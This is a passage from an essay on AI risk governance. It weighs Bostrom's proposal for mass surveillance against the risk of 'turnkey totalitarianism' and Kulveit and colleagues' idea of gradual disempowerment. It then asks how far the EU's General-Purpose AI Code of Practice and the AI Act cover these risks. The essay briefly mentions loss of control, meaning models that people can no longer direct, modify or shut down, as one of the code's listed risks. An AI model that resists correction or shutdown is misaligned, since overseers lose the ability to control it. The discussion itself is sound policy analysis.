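Surveillance is the most serious case. A system that can find a terrorist among millions of people can also find the organisers of a strike. Kulveit and colleagues say governments have stayed responsive partly because police officers might disobey and citizens might revolt, and mass surveillance weakens both of these checks. Bostrom accepts that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that building such a system would be risky even if it were kept switched off, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

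He proposes that several independent parties must approve any use of the system, and that each official should see only the information needed for a particular decision. He adds that a careful project in calm times might be safer than a hasty one after an attack. Both points are reasonable, but the safeguard depends on courts and officials remaining independent for as long as the system exists, and gradual disempowerment would erode that independence. Mass surveillance is a poor response to accumulative risk because it would help most against a single devastating attack and do the most damage where people were already losing influence.

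It makes sense to begin with measures that don't involve watching everyone. Fixing software flaws, keeping paper records and checking the customers of a few biological suppliers make attacks less likely or less damaging, while giving a government very little extra power over its citizens. Bostrom also recommends starting with partial measures like these, but warns that they would cover only some of the dangers.

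### What European rules cover

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows which risks regulators have put first. The code is voluntary, but companies that develop the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
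2. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
3. Cyber offence, such as large attacks on critical infrastructure.
4. Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

This list suits Kasirzadeh's scenario fairly well. It includes cyberattacks, engineered germs and manipulation, and its first and third risks mostly concern people who mean harm. Gradual disempowerment is much harder to find in the list. The code's definition of loss of control covers models that people can't correct, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, a firm may be able to switch its AI off at any time and choose not to because it would lose money.

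The code requires companies to look for other systemic risks, and it mentions concentration of power and threats to economic security and democratic processes. It also recognises that risks can compound or be hard to reverse. A company could decide to study gradual disempowerment, but the list of four risks doesn't require it to.

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems address the problem more directly. They cover uses such as sorting job applications, and they require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override them and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. These requirements address the risk that a supervisor will approve everything the system recommends, but not the risk that employers will no longer need applicants.

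The code also makes each company responsible for assessing its own models. Vredenburgh's objection to judging AI systems one at a time applies here, since a single model may add very little to the danger. If a thousand firms each replaced a tenth of their staff using models from five developers, all five could assess their models honestly and find no reason to hold back a release.
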